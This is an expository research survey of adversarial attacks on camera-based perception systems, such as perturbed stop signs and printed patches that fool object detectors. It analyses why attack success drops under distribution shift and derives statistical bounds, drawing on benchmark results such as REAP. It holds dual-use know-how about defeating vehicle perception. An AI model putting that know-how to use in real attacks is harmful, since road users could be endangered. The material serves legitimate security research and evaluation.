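# Distribution shift between training and deployment data in adversarial attacks on video perception systems

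## How a perturbation computed on images meets a live camera feed

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image or scene, found by optimisation, that makes a vision model err. In a standard example from Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues' *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a neural network classifies a picture of a stop sign as a speed limit sign after noise too faint for people to notice is added. Such errors matter for video perception systems, the cameras and software that cars, robots and surveillance equipment use to find objects in video, because a car that misses a stop sign may not stop.

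A perturbation is computed on one set of images, but the target system receives different ones, the frames from its own camera in whatever weather and traffic it encounters. Attacks that do well on a dataset often do worse on a live feed, and sometimes have no effect. Distribution shift, a difference between the probability distributions of two sets of data, explains only part of this loss, although it is a common explanation. The rest has causes unrelated to the data. A tester who cannot tell these causes apart may take an attack's failure in a badly matched test as evidence that the system is safe.

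### From the scene to the brakes

When a car approaches a stop sign, light from the sign first passes through the camera's lens, which slightly blurs the sign and bends its outline. The bending can be severe. According to *Impact of Video Compression Artifacts on Fisheye Camera Visual Perception Tasks* (2024), the cameras that cover the area close to a car need a horizontal field of view of 190 degrees and have high radial distortion. A flat pattern near the edge of such a view appears curved on the sensor.

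The sensor turns light into numbers and adds some noise. *OASIS* (2026), which proposes a new way to compress vehicle video, describes a car platform with eight sensors, each recording 1280 by 960 pixels at 36 frames per second. A distant sign covers only a few of those pixels, so before any software runs, the sensor has already lost the finest detail of any pattern printed on it.

Each pixel records only one colour, so the image signal processor, which turns a camera's raw readings into a finished image, has to estimate the others. *AdaptiveISP* (2024) divides the processor's work into two parts. The first works on the raw readings. It replaces defective pixels, corrects the black level and lens shading, and estimates the missing colours (demosaicing). The second adjusts the resulting image's colours, removes noise, sharpens edges and compresses the range of brightness. Cameras differ in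 the details and order of these steps, and *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) places noise removal in the raw part. It says that noise removal aims to suppress random noise while preserving fine texture, so this step could plausibly either remove a fine adversarial pattern or preserve it. In the conventional chain described by *FreqAdapt* (2026), the processor finishes by rounding the image to 8 bits per colour channel and applying lossy compression. The sensors in the car platform above record 12 bits, or 4,096 levels, while 8 bits allow only 256.

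In a car, camera frames often travel over a long cable, so an encoding chip may compress them with a video standard such as H.264 before they reach the main processor. Tests of compression usually measure how much a frame can be compressed before a detector starts to miss ordinary objects. A setting that passes such a test could still erase a perturbation, which depends on much finer detail than the outline of a car does.

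Software then resizes the frame to the detector's input dimensions, which shrinks the distant sign again. The detector, a neural network, outputs boxes with a label and a confidence for each. A tracker links these boxes from frame to frame and can keep following an object through a few missed detections. Finally, the system decides whether to brake or carry on. The safety review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) groups this whole process into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Most published attacks target the detector, in the middle of the chain, and most researchers also evaluate the attacks there.

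### Kinds of perturbation and how to score them

In a digital attack, the attacker edits the pixels that enter the model, while a physical attacker controls only objects or surroundings, so any change must pass through the whole chain above before it reaches the model. The faint noise on the stop sign picture is digital and fitted to that one picture. A perturbation meant for a live feed has to work on frames the camera hasn't captured yet.

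A universal perturbation is one fixed perturbation for many different images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, defined it with two conditions. Write $\mu$ for a distribution of images, $k(x)$ for the label that the model gives image $x$, and $v$ for the perturbation. Then $v$ must be small, $\|v\|_p \le \xi$, and it must change the label of most images:

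$$P_{x \sim \mu}\big(k(x+v) \neq k(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

A "universal" perturbation is universal only over a particular distribution of images, $\mu$. One such perturbation, computed on 10,000 ImageNet images for the network GoogLeNet, changed the label the network gave to 78.9% of images in a separate ImageNet validation set. The definition doesn't guarantee that the perturbation will work on a different $\mu$, such as views through a windscreen at dusk.

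An adversarial patch is a visible perturbation confined to one region of an image, which someone can print and place in a scene. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and a classifier labeled the image "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker of the patch beside the banana, the classifier labeled the image "toaster" with 99% confidence.

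Printed objects turn and recede as the camera moves, which is the reason for transformation averaging: optimising a perturbation for its average effect over random changes of view, light and scale. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the method under the name expectation over transformation, and used it to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that a classifier took it for a rifle from most sides. They score an object $x'$ by

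$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[C(t(x'), y_{adv})\big]$$

where $T$ is the chosen distribution of views, $t(x')$ is the object under one of those views, and $C$ equals 1 when the model gives the attacker's intended label and 0 otherwise. The score is simply the share of views in which the attack works, and it depends on $T$ just as universality depends on $\mu$.

All of these methods are easiest with full access to the model. When the target is closed, a tester can optimise a perturbation against a surrogate, a model that is open to inspection, and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the usual sequence as training a surrogate, attacking it, and then applying the result to the target. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), surrogates trained with 800 queries produced inputs that commercial classifiers from Amazon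 and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the time, respectively.

The attack success rate is the share of correctly detected objects that the detector misses or misclassifies once the perturbation is added. If a detector finds 80 of 100 signs without a patch and misses 60 of those 80 with it, the rate is 75%. The 20 signs it never found do not count. Not all papers use this definition. The 78.9% for GoogLeNet is a share of all images, including those the model misclassified without the perturbation. Papers also differ on whether they count frames, photographs or whole drives, so percentages from two papers may not be comparable.

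### Three sets of data

Machine learning conventionally assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, an assumption that, as Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, point out, rarely holds in the real world. An attack on a fielded system involves three distributions, and any two of them can differ:

- the detector training data, on which the developer trained the model;
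- the optimisation data, on which the attacker or tester computed the perturbation;
- the deployment feed, the frames that the system receives from its own camera.

If the feed differs from the detector's training data, the detector makes mistakes even with no attacker present. Adhikarla and colleagues mention driving models whose training data lack night scenes. If the feed differs from the images used to optimise the perturbation, the perturbation may lose its effect while the detector works normally. Both problems can occur in a night-time test, where a missed sign is weak evidence that the perturbation worked unless the tester also knows how often the detector misses the same sign without the perturbation. NIST lists access to data distributed like the training data among the common assumptions about partly informed attackers, but an attacker with that access still knows nothing about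 the feed.

Hodge and colleagues distinguish three types of shift. With $x$ for an image and $y$ for its correct label, they are as follows.

Covariate shift changes $p(x)$, the distribution of images, but leaves $p(y|x)$ unchanged. It occurs when a model trained on daytime pictures is deployed at night. It also occurs when a camera starts to produce blurred images, since a blurred stop sign is still a stop sign. Another example is a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where vehicles, weather and road layout all differ from what its designers expected.

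Label shift changes $p(y)$, how common each label is, while $p(x|y)$, how objects with a given label look, stays fixed. For example, when a camera moves from a motorway to a town centre, cyclists become common but look roughly the same as before (a real move would also change the backgrounds). This can change an attack's average success without changing its effect on any single kind of object. If a perturbation hides lorries well and cyclists badly, its average success falls in the town centre, even though it hides lorries as well as it did on the motorway.

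Concept shift changes $p(y|x)$ but not $p(x)$. The camera delivers the same images, but some of the correct labels change, for instance because an operator reclassifies a person pushing a bicycle from cyclist to pedestrian. This is probably the least important type of shift for perturbations, because it changes what counts as an error more than it changes what the model does.

### Why fielded success can fall short of reported success

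At least five things can open a gap between the success rate in a paper and the success rate on a live feed.

1. The optimisation data hold too few images. The perturbation then fits those images and works less well on others from the very same source. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet on somewhat more than 30% of unseen images when they used only 500 images, against roughly 80% with 10,000. Statistical theory can put bounds on a gap of this kind.

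2. The scenes differ. The street has other backgrounds, other weather and other sizes of object than the dataset.

3. The rendering or capture differs. Many experiments paste a patch into an image digitally, where its colours are exact. A real patch goes through a printer, a lens, an image signal processor and perhaps a video codec. Athalye and colleagues found large colour errors even in good commercial 3D prints. The dataset images went through cameras of their own as well, with different processing.

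4. The fielded system runs a different model. The perturbation that changed 78.9% of labels on GoogLeNet changed between 39.2% and 46.2% on five other networks. The kind of images and the perturbation stayed the same, so the model alone accounts for the drop.

5. System logic after the detector absorbs the error. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) evaluated five attacks that succeeded against the detector about 45% of the time on average. None made the simulated car run a stop sign at any speed common on such roads. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and under one of the attacks the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, which was plenty for the tracker. Some commercial cars go further and remember a detected sign until they have passed it, as *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic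 Sign Recognition* (2024) found.

Strictly speaking, only the changes in the scene and in how it is captured are distribution shift. A shortage of optimisation images causes ordinary overfitting, which would weaken the attack even if the feed matched the dataset. A different model, or a tracker that retains earlier detections, changes how frames are processed after they arrive. An attacker can deal with shift by collecting more varied images, but this will not make a tracker drop a sign it is already tracking.

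Field tests tend to change several conditions at once. Brown and colleagues tried their printed patch on a third-party phone app, and it worked only when it filled a significant part of the picture. The app ran an unknown model, and the patch had gone through a printer and a phone camera. They suspected the printing because they had not optimised for it, but they could not tell from the test which change was responsible.

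### The dispute of 2016 and 2017

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio began the argument over whether perturbations survive a camera. They printed clean and perturbed images on office paper, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped the photos automatically and ran a classifier on them. With the simplest attack at its strongest setting, the classifier misclassified about two thirds of the photos of perturbed images and about a fifth of the photos of clean ones.

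The researchers' most refined method survived printing and photography much less well than their simple one. In digital form it fooled the classifier on 99% of images, but after printing and photography this fell to 40%, not far above the 29% error on clean photographs from the same run. They defined the destruction rate as the share of images that the model classifies correctly again after photography, among those it classified correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed. The rate was 12.5% for the simple method and 72.2% for the refined one. They thought that the refined method relied on subtle adjustments to exact pixel values, which a camera easily disturbs. Separate digital tests fit this explanation. Changes in brightness and contrast did little damage, while blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80 or 90% of the refined perturbations.

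Earlier tests photographed printed adversarial images in normal indoor light, with the camera pointed roughly straight at the page. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected that a car's camera moves. They printed perturbed stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. For one attack on the YOLO detector, the destruction rate, which is the share of adversarial images that stop working once photographed, rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres. They also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it. The detector rarely misread them. In one run it reported a sports ball for two frames and was right in the rest. They argued that a simple majority vote over recent frames would deal with such errors.

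The data were more limited than the paper's title suggests. At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected even the clean printed signs in only 28% of photographs, which left little room to measure an attack's effect. Greater distance also did not always weaken an attack. One coarser pattern, computed against a classifier, cut detection to 70% of the clean rate at 0.5 metres and to 23% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues took this to mean that each perturbation works best at a particular distance and less well when the camera is nearer or farther away. The data support this better than the stronger claim that distance defeats perturbations. They left open whether anyone could build a perturbation that works under most viewing conditions.

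Athalye and colleagues responded the same year with transformation averaging. In 100 photographs of their printed turtle from many sides, the classifier labeled the turtle a rifle in 82, made some other mistake in 16 and was right in 2. A printed baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labeled that way in 59. These results showed that a change of viewpoint is not enough to protect a model. They did not show whether the attack would work on a car's perception system, since the experiment tested a classifier and included no detector or moving vehicle. Athalye and colleagues stated that their method gives no guarantee for views outside the distribution chosen for the averaging.

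*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested stop signs that another group had made to fool a classifier. That group's procedure first cropped each image to the sign and resized it, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. The signs did not fool two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, when the detectors were given whole images.

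*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reports that a poster over a stop sign fooled YOLO in 72.5% of outdoor video frames, and stickers did so in 63.5%. The poster also fooled Faster R-CNN, in 85.9% of frames in the laboratory and 40.2% outdoors.

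## What theory predicts about success on unseen data

Suppose a tester has measured how often a fixed perturbation works on one set of frames and wants to predict how often it will work on a camera feed. If the tester knows how much the two sources of frames differ, statistical theory gives a lower bound on the success rate on the feed. This bound is often too low to be of much practical use, but deriving it is still worthwhile because it separates the error due to testing on too few frames from the error due to testing on frames unlike those in the feed.

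### A lower limit on success

Write $s(x)=1$ if the attack succeeds on frame $x$, and $s(x)=0$ if it fails. The success rate over a distribution of frames $D$ is then an expectation:

$$A(D)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[s(x)]$$

Let $P$ be the distribution of test frames and $Q$ the distribution of deployment frames. Both include only frames in which the detector finds the object when the perturbation is absent, to match the definition of attack success rate. The tester wants to know $A(Q)$, the attack success rate on $Q$, but has only $\hat{A}$, the share of successes among $N$ frames from $P$.

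Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent, bounded quantities, limits the sampling error. The chance that $\hat{A}$ exceeds $A(P)$ by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2Nt^2}$. Setting this chance equal to a small number $a$ and solving for $t$ gives, with probability at least $1-a$,

$$A(P)\ \ge\ \hat{A}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/a)}{2N}}$$

This requires the tester to fix the perturbation before looking at the test frames. It doesn't apply to the optimisation data, because the attacker chose the perturbation for its success on those images. The original algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues stops only when success on the optimisation images passes a target, so a high success rate on them is no evidence of success on other images.

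The second step goes from $P$ to $Q$. It uses the total variation distance, which Hore and Barber (2026), in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, define as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_{B}|P(B)-Q(B)|$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same frame. Now let $S$ be the set of frames on which the attack succeeds. Then $A(P)=P(S)$ and $A(Q)=Q(S)$, so the difference between them is the gap for one particular event, and it cannot exceed the largest gap over all events. Putting the two steps together gives

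$$A(Q)\ \ge\ \hat{A}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/a)}{2N}}-d_{TV}(P,Q)$$

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound of the same form for the ordinary errors of a classifier trained on one source of data and used on another. Their bound has an extra term for differences in how the two sources label the same input. The attack bound doesn't need this term if there is no concept shift, meaning that a frame that counts as a success under one distribution also counts as a success under the other.

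The bound also assumes that $s$ stays the same, so neither term covers a loss caused by a different detector or by a tracker. If the tester pasted the patch in digitally but the feed shows a printed one, $x$ has to be the finished frame with the patch in it, and every difference in colour or blur from printing and capture counts towards $d_{TV}$.

By the same argument, success on the feed can also be higher than in the test by up to the sum of the two terms. This matters more to someone defending a system, because an attack that fails on most test frames may do considerably better on a feed that those frames represent badly.

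### Correlated frames and the effective sample size

If an attack succeeds on 90% of 18,000 held-out frames, Hoeffding's inequality with $a=0.05$ gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln 20/36{,}000}$, or about 1 percentage point. If the total variation distance between the test frames and the deployment feed is 0.3, success on the feed should be at least about 59%.

But suppose the 18,000 frames come from 60 clips of 300 frames each. At 30 frames a second, each clip lasts ten seconds and shows much the same sign, in the same light, on the same street, so its frames are far from independent. If the within-clip correlation is $\rho=0.5$ and the success rate is 90%, an attack that fails on one frame will fail on another frame from the same clip 55% of the time, compared with 10% if the frames were independent.

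Survey statisticians handle clustered samples with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an average. For clips of $m$ frames it is

$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1+299\times 0.5 = 150.5$$

Dividing 18,000 by 150.5 gives an effective sample size of about 120. The 95% margin becomes $\sqrt{\ln 20/240}$, or about 11 points. The guaranteed minimum success rate on the feed falls from about 59% to about 49%.

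The same correction would apply to a failed attack. If the attack had succeeded on only 10% of these frames, the two terms would still allow a success rate of up to about 51% on the feed.

Using an effective sample size in Hoeffding's inequality is an approximation, because the inequality bounds the probability of large errors and the design effect describes only variance. An average over the clustered frames has the same variance as an average over 120 independent ones, but large errors may not be equally rare. The tester also has to estimate $\rho$ from the same 60 clips.

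A stricter method exists. Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, set out an inequality by Svante Janson that draws a link between any two observations that may depend on each other. *Hölder-type inequalities and their applications to concentration and correlation bounds* (2015) gives the result in a convenient form for quantities between 0 and 1:

$$\Pr\big(\hat{A}-A(P)\ge t\big)\ \le\ \exp\!\left(-\frac{2t^2N}{\chi}\right)$$

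$\chi$ is roughly the smallest number of groups the frames can be sorted into so that no group contains two linked frames. In the example, the first frames of all the clips form one group of 60 independent frames, the second frames form another, and so on, for a total of 300 groups. So $N/\chi = 60$, which gives a margin of about 16 points and a floor of about 44%. This calculation in effect treats each clip as a single observation, and the floor holds however strongly frames within a clip are correlated.

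Even 60 may overstate the number of independent samples. If the clips come from 12 drives, and clips from the same drive share a route and weather, the strict count is 12 and the margin grows to about 35 points.

In planning a test, the number of clips matters far more than their length. At $\rho=0.5$, doubling every clip to 600 frames leaves the effective sample size at about 120, and keeping only ten frames from each clip reduces it to about 109. A strict margin of 5 points requires about 600 independent clips.

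Most of the published digital results come from separate photographs, so this problem barely affects them. On 50,000 independent images, the sampling margin is about half a point. For the six networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked, success on the validation images was at most 2.4 points below success on the optimisation images. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method that changed the labels of 93.28% of the 50,000 validation images for GoogLeNet, compared with 78.9% in the original work, and averaged 95.92% over five networks. With enough images, attacks generalise well to new images from the same dataset. But the optimisation and validation images both came from ImageNet, so the shift term was close to zero by design.

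### Why the shift term is loose and hard to measure

The shift term reflects the worst case wherever the distributions differ. Suppose 70% of the feed looks like the test data and 30% consists of night scenes that the test data lack, and ignore sampling error. The attack succeeds on 90% of the familiar frames. If it fails on every night frame, overall success is 63%, close to the bound's minimum of 60%. If it works on half of the night frames, overall success is 78%, and if it works on 90% of them, overall success stays at 90%. The total variation distance is 0.3 in all three cases because it measures the proportion of new frames, not how the detector responds to them.

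Two cameras with different noise patterns are a more extreme case. In principle, a computer could tell their frames apart almost every time, so the distance would be near 1 and the guaranteed floor would be zero, even though the attack might work equally well on both cameras.

A tester also cannot simply measure the distance. Hore and Barber proved that, for continuous distributions, any upper confidence limit on total variation that is valid without further assumptions must equal 1, the largest possible value, with probability at least $1-a$. This holds for samples of any size, even when the two distributions are identical and each observation is a single number. This is because two finite samples from continuous distributions never share a value, so the data are always consistent with distributions that do not overlap.

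Digital images are discrete, because each pixel takes one of a finite number of values, but there are too many possible images for this to help much. For data with $K$ possible values, Hore and Barber cite earlier results that reliable estimation needs many more than $K/\log K$ samples. For an 8-bit greyscale image of 1280 by 960 pixels, $K$ has almost three million digits. Real scenes make up a tiny fraction of the possible images, but a tester can use this only by making assumptions about which images those are.

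Lower limits on the distance are much easier to get. A tester can pick any event and compare how often it occurs in the two samples. Apart from sampling error, the distance is at least the difference between those two frequencies. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) develops this idea, using classifiers to tell the two samples apart. The paper applies it to climate data, but the same reasoning holds for video. If a classifier labels 65% of feed frames and 35% of test frames as "feed", the distance is at least about 0.3. However, guaranteeing a minimum attack success rate requires an upper limit on the distance. A two-sample test doesn't provide one either, since failing to find a difference doesn't establish that the distributions are close.

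Several researchers have tried to replace total variation with something more tractable. Hore and Barber add the same random noise to both sets of data before comparing them, which makes it possible to compute a valid upper limit on the distance between the noisy distributions. The limit would apply to an attack on frames with that noise added, which is a different and probably weaker attack, since noise badly damaged some of the perturbations in the early printing experiments. High dimension is also a problem for this method, because with little noise the samples remain so far apart that the upper limit stays near 1, and with a lot of noise all distributions look alike. The method can remain informative if the data lie near a low-dimensional linear subspace. It is an open question whether this extends to curved surfaces, which probably describe natural images better.

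Ben-David and colleagues instead measured the distance between distributions using only the events that a limited class of models can pick out. This fits attacks rather well because, for a model with two labels, a perturbation succeeds exactly where $k(x)$ and $k(x+v)$ disagree, and one of their lemmas limits how much the disagreement between two models in the class can change from one distribution to another. The resulting distance is never larger than its total variation counterpart and can be estimated from finite samples. The number of samples needed depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for a neural network, and 18,000 independent frames from each source, the error term in their estimate is about 97, while the distance itself cannot exceed 2.

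Two other bounds use different distances. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) limits a model's worst-case risk over all distributions within a given Hellinger distance (another measure of overlap) of the original. It needs no access to the model's internals, but the user still has to decide how large the distance might be. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. This suits cameras better, because a slight colour change in every frame counts as a small shift. However, the guarantee doesn't cover ordinary detectors, only smoothed models, whose outputs average over random changes to the input.

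Sampling from the deployed camera's feed, when possible, is better than relying on any of these bounds. If a tester records frames with that camera and adds the perturbation to them, the scenes no longer differ, and only sampling error remains for this digital version of the attack.

### Why universal perturbations should partly survive a shift

The bound doesn't account for how the detector works. A more informative prediction requires an explanation of why one fixed pattern works on many images, and the main explanation is geometric. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label, separated by decision boundaries. For each image $x$, the shortest perturbation $r(x)$ that reaches the nearest boundary meets it at a right angle. If these perturbations pointed in unrelated directions for different images, a universal perturbation would have to be about as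 large as random noise with the same effect.

In practice it is far smaller. For ImageNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that random noise needs a length of about 20,000, in units of pixel values, to change most labels, while their universal perturbations had a length of 2,000. They collected the directions $r(x)$ for many images and found that most of them lay close to a subspace with relatively few dimensions. A random vector of length 2,000 from a 100-dimensional version of this subspace changed the labels of nearly 38% of images that they had not used to find the subspace. Random vectors of the same length from the whole space changed about 10%.

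Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues turned this into theorems in a follow-up paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017). They first treated each boundary as flat near the image. If the directions $r(x)$ all lie close to an $m$-dimensional subspace, there is a single vector that changes the label of most images when it is either added or subtracted. Its length is of order $\sqrt{m}$ times the distance to the boundary, while random noise needs a length of order $\sqrt{d}$ times that distance, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. For a linear classifier with $L$ labels, $m$ is only $L-1$. For deep networks, $m$ is larger than the number of labels, and the flat model predicts larger perturbations than those found in experiments.

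Curvature accounts for the rest. Someone walking parallel to a straight wall never reaches it, but if the wall bends round them, walking sideways gets there too. The researchers call a boundary positively curved when it bends around the image in this way. Suppose a subspace of dimension $m$ exists in which, for almost every image, all but a share $\beta$ of directions have curvature of at least $\kappa$. Then there is a universal perturbation $v$ that changes the label of at least a share $1-\delta-\beta$ of images, with length

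$$\|v\|_2\ \le\ \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

The more sharply the boundaries curve, the smaller the perturbation can be.

They tested the assumption on LeNet, a small network, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. They used 100 images to find the directions in which the boundary curved most on average, and it curved the same way around 1,000 other images. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions changed the labels of nearly 85% of validation images, and were one fifth as long as random noise would have needed to be.

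The theorem covers images from one distribution and requires its condition to hold for almost all of them. But the proof treats each image separately and then averages, so it extends easily to a shifted feed. If the condition holds for a share $g$ of feed frames, a random perturbation of suitable length from the subspace should succeed on the feed at an average rate of at least $g(1-\delta-\beta)$. With $g=0.7$ and a guaranteed rate of 85% on the original images, this lower bound is about 60%. The bound falls in proportion to the number of frames that lose the shared curvature, which suggests that a moderate shift would make a universal perturbation less effective but not useless.

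This prediction concerns averages over random perturbations, and an attacker's optimised perturbation may depend more on the images used to create it. These experiments, which used validation images from the same datasets, also do not establish the value of $g$ for street scenes. Moving a perturbation from one dataset to another is a more direct test. The theorems concern small changes spread over the whole image, so they may have little bearing on a conspicuous patch.

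Some support comes from *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, in which Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) shifted perturbations horizontally and vertically relative to the images. Once the shift exceeded eight pixels, the success rate of perturbations fitted to one image fell to the 10% expected by chance, while universal perturbations kept some of their effect. However, the universal perturbations transferred to other networks less well than the image-specific ones did. This is compatible with Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' earlier finding that different networks share some of their curved directions, if the sharing is limited. A universal perturbation might therefore work fairly well on new scenes but still fail on a new model.

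The geometry also suggests that training a network to resist a few harmful directions is a weak defence, because if a whole subspace contains such directions, the others remain. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained one network on images that carried ten universal perturbations, then computed a new perturbation against the retrained network. The new perturbation still changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7% before retraining.

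### A guarantee for random transformations

A deployed perturbation also varies in appearance, as it turns, shrinks or fades. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, gave a guarantee for this kind of variation. They fix a finite set of images and call a transformed copy of the perturbation effective if it changes more than a share $\gamma$ of their labels. Let $p$ be the probability that a random transformation leaves the perturbation effective, and $\hat{p}$ the share of effective copies among $n$ sampled transformations. If

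$$n\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2\psi^2}\ln\frac{2}{\phi}$$

then $\hat{p}$ is within $\psi$ of $p$ with probability at least $1-\phi$. For an accuracy of 5 points and 95% confidence, this gives $n=738$.

This is the earlier sampling bound in a two-sided form, with transformations in place of frames. The number of samples it requires doesn't depend on image size or the complexity of the transformations. In one test with random noise, 96.1% of transformed copies were effective, so the true proportion is above 91.1% with 95% confidence.

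The guarantee's key assumption is that the deployed transformations come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, and that this distribution is known well enough to sample from. For a camera on a moving car, nobody knows the exact distribution of distance, blur and light. Xu and Singh claim the guarantee only for random noise, not for their tests with rotation, scaling or unknown distortions. The guarantee also covers only the chosen images, so both terms of the earlier bound apply again to other frames. In their setting, the transformation alters the perturbation before it is added to an unchanged image, as with a sticker on a lens, whereas a camera that views a patch in the street transforms the whole scene.

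Their experiments show what can happen when the assumption fails. They optimised one perturbation for simulated fog and counted a copy as effective if it changed more than 60% of labels. Under fog, 95.2% of copies were effective, compared with 3.9% under JPEG compression and 0.1% under small rotations, shifts and changes of scale. When they optimised a perturbation over a broad mixture of generic distortions, between 58.3% and 90.4% of copies were effective on every type of distortion tested, including many it had not been optimised for. In both cases the distributions of transformations used for optimisation and testing probably overlapped very little, so the total variation bound would have guaranteed almost nothing. The fog perturbation did about as badly as the bound allowed, but the perturbation optimised over the mixture did far better.

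The 60% threshold also does not count perturbations that remain partly effective. A standard universal perturbation changed 95.5% of labels without any transformation. After random rotations of up to 20 degrees, none of the rotated copies passed the threshold, but they still changed 16.3% of labels on average.

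## Digital experiments that change the data

The geometric theory suggests that a universal perturbation should lose some, but not all, of its effect on unfamiliar images. Digital experiments can test this because a researcher can change the images while keeping the detector and the attack method the same. Most published experiments also change something else, often the detector or the method of drawing a patch into the image, so it takes some care to work out which change weakened the attack.

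### Real and synthetic road signs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, built a benchmark from 14,651 real traffic signs in 8,433 photographs from Mapillary Vistas, a public collection of street scenes from around the world. For each sign, the researchers worked out how a patch stuck to it would look. They wanted to avoid the weaknesses of earlier tests, which used either photographs of printed patches, which are realistic but few, or patches pasted at random into thousands of images, which ignore the angle and light of the scene. A 2023 revision added a version with 100 sign classes. The comparison with synthetic signs uses the original version, REAP-S, which sorts signs into 11 classes by shape and size.

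Software traces the outline of each sign and, for most shapes, matches four points on it to the same points on a flat template. This gives the perspective, so that a patch measured in inches lands on the sign at roughly the right size and tilt. The software then adjusts the patch's pixel values $P$ to the light in the photograph:

$$P_{\text{relit}}=\alpha P+\beta$$

Here $\beta$ sets the brightness and $\alpha$ the contrast. A template sign's pixels range from the darkest possible value to the brightest, but the same sign in a photograph almost always covers a narrower range. The researchers set $\beta$ to the 20th percentile of the photographed sign's pixel values and $\alpha$ to the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles, so a patch on a dim, hazy sign becomes dim and hazy too.

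To check the rendering, they photographed 11 real signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, and compared the rendered patches with the photographed ones. The root mean square error in pixel values was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. That error is probably small enough for a bold patch, but it is nearly three times the largest pixel change (10 out of 255) allowed in many studies of faint perturbations.

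The attack used one patch for each class of sign and assumed full access to the detector. For REAP-S, the researchers optimised each patch on 50 images and tested it on the rest. Their success rate leaves out signs that the detector missed without the patch.

For the synthetic comparison, they took one drawn sign per class, rotated it by up to 15 degrees and pasted it at random positions onto photographs. The test backgrounds came from the benchmark's own street scenes, which kept the surroundings similar. They also set the detectors' confidence thresholds so that each detector missed about the same share of unpatched signs on both benchmarks, for example about 20% for Faster R-CNN. The attack success rates were:

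| Detector | Patch | Synthetic signs | Real signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Small (10 × 10 inches) | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| YOLOF | Small | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| DINO | Small | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | Large (two of 10 × 20 inches) | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | Large | 100% | 86.1% |
| DINO | Large | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The small patch succeeded about half as often on real signs as on synthetic ones, or less. The large patch's success rate was only 13 to 18 points lower on real signs. Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be a smaller threat than people had believed, and argue that a large patch would attract attention. Their data support that conclusion for small patches. But a conspicuous patch that makes a detector miss more than 80% of the signs it would otherwise find is still a serious problem for a car that reaches the sign before anyone removes the patch.

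They also conclude that success on synthetic signs does not predict success on real ones. This holds for the success rates themselves. On YOLOF, the small patch succeeded on 100% of synthetic signs in seven of the 11 classes, but on between 25% and 89% of real signs in those classes. The ranking of classes was much more consistent. Classes that resisted the patch in synthetic form mostly resisted it in real form too, and the paper's results by class give a rank correlation of roughly 0.85 on both Faster R-CNN and YOLOF. A synthetic test may therefore identify the most vulnerable signs while badly overstating how vulnerable they are. Sign size probably explains part of the ranking, since a ten-inch patch covers much more of a small diamond sign than of a large one. On Faster R-CNN, the patch succeeded 89% of the time on the small diamond sign and 6% of the time on the large one.

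Lighting might explain a little under half of the gap between synthetic and real signs for small patches. When the researchers left out the lighting adjustment during testing, attack success rose by 14 points on Faster R-CNN and 23 points on YOLOF, compared with small-patch gaps of 34 and 50 points. Contrast is the likely reason, since an unadjusted patch keeps its full range of colours on a sign that has lost much of its own.

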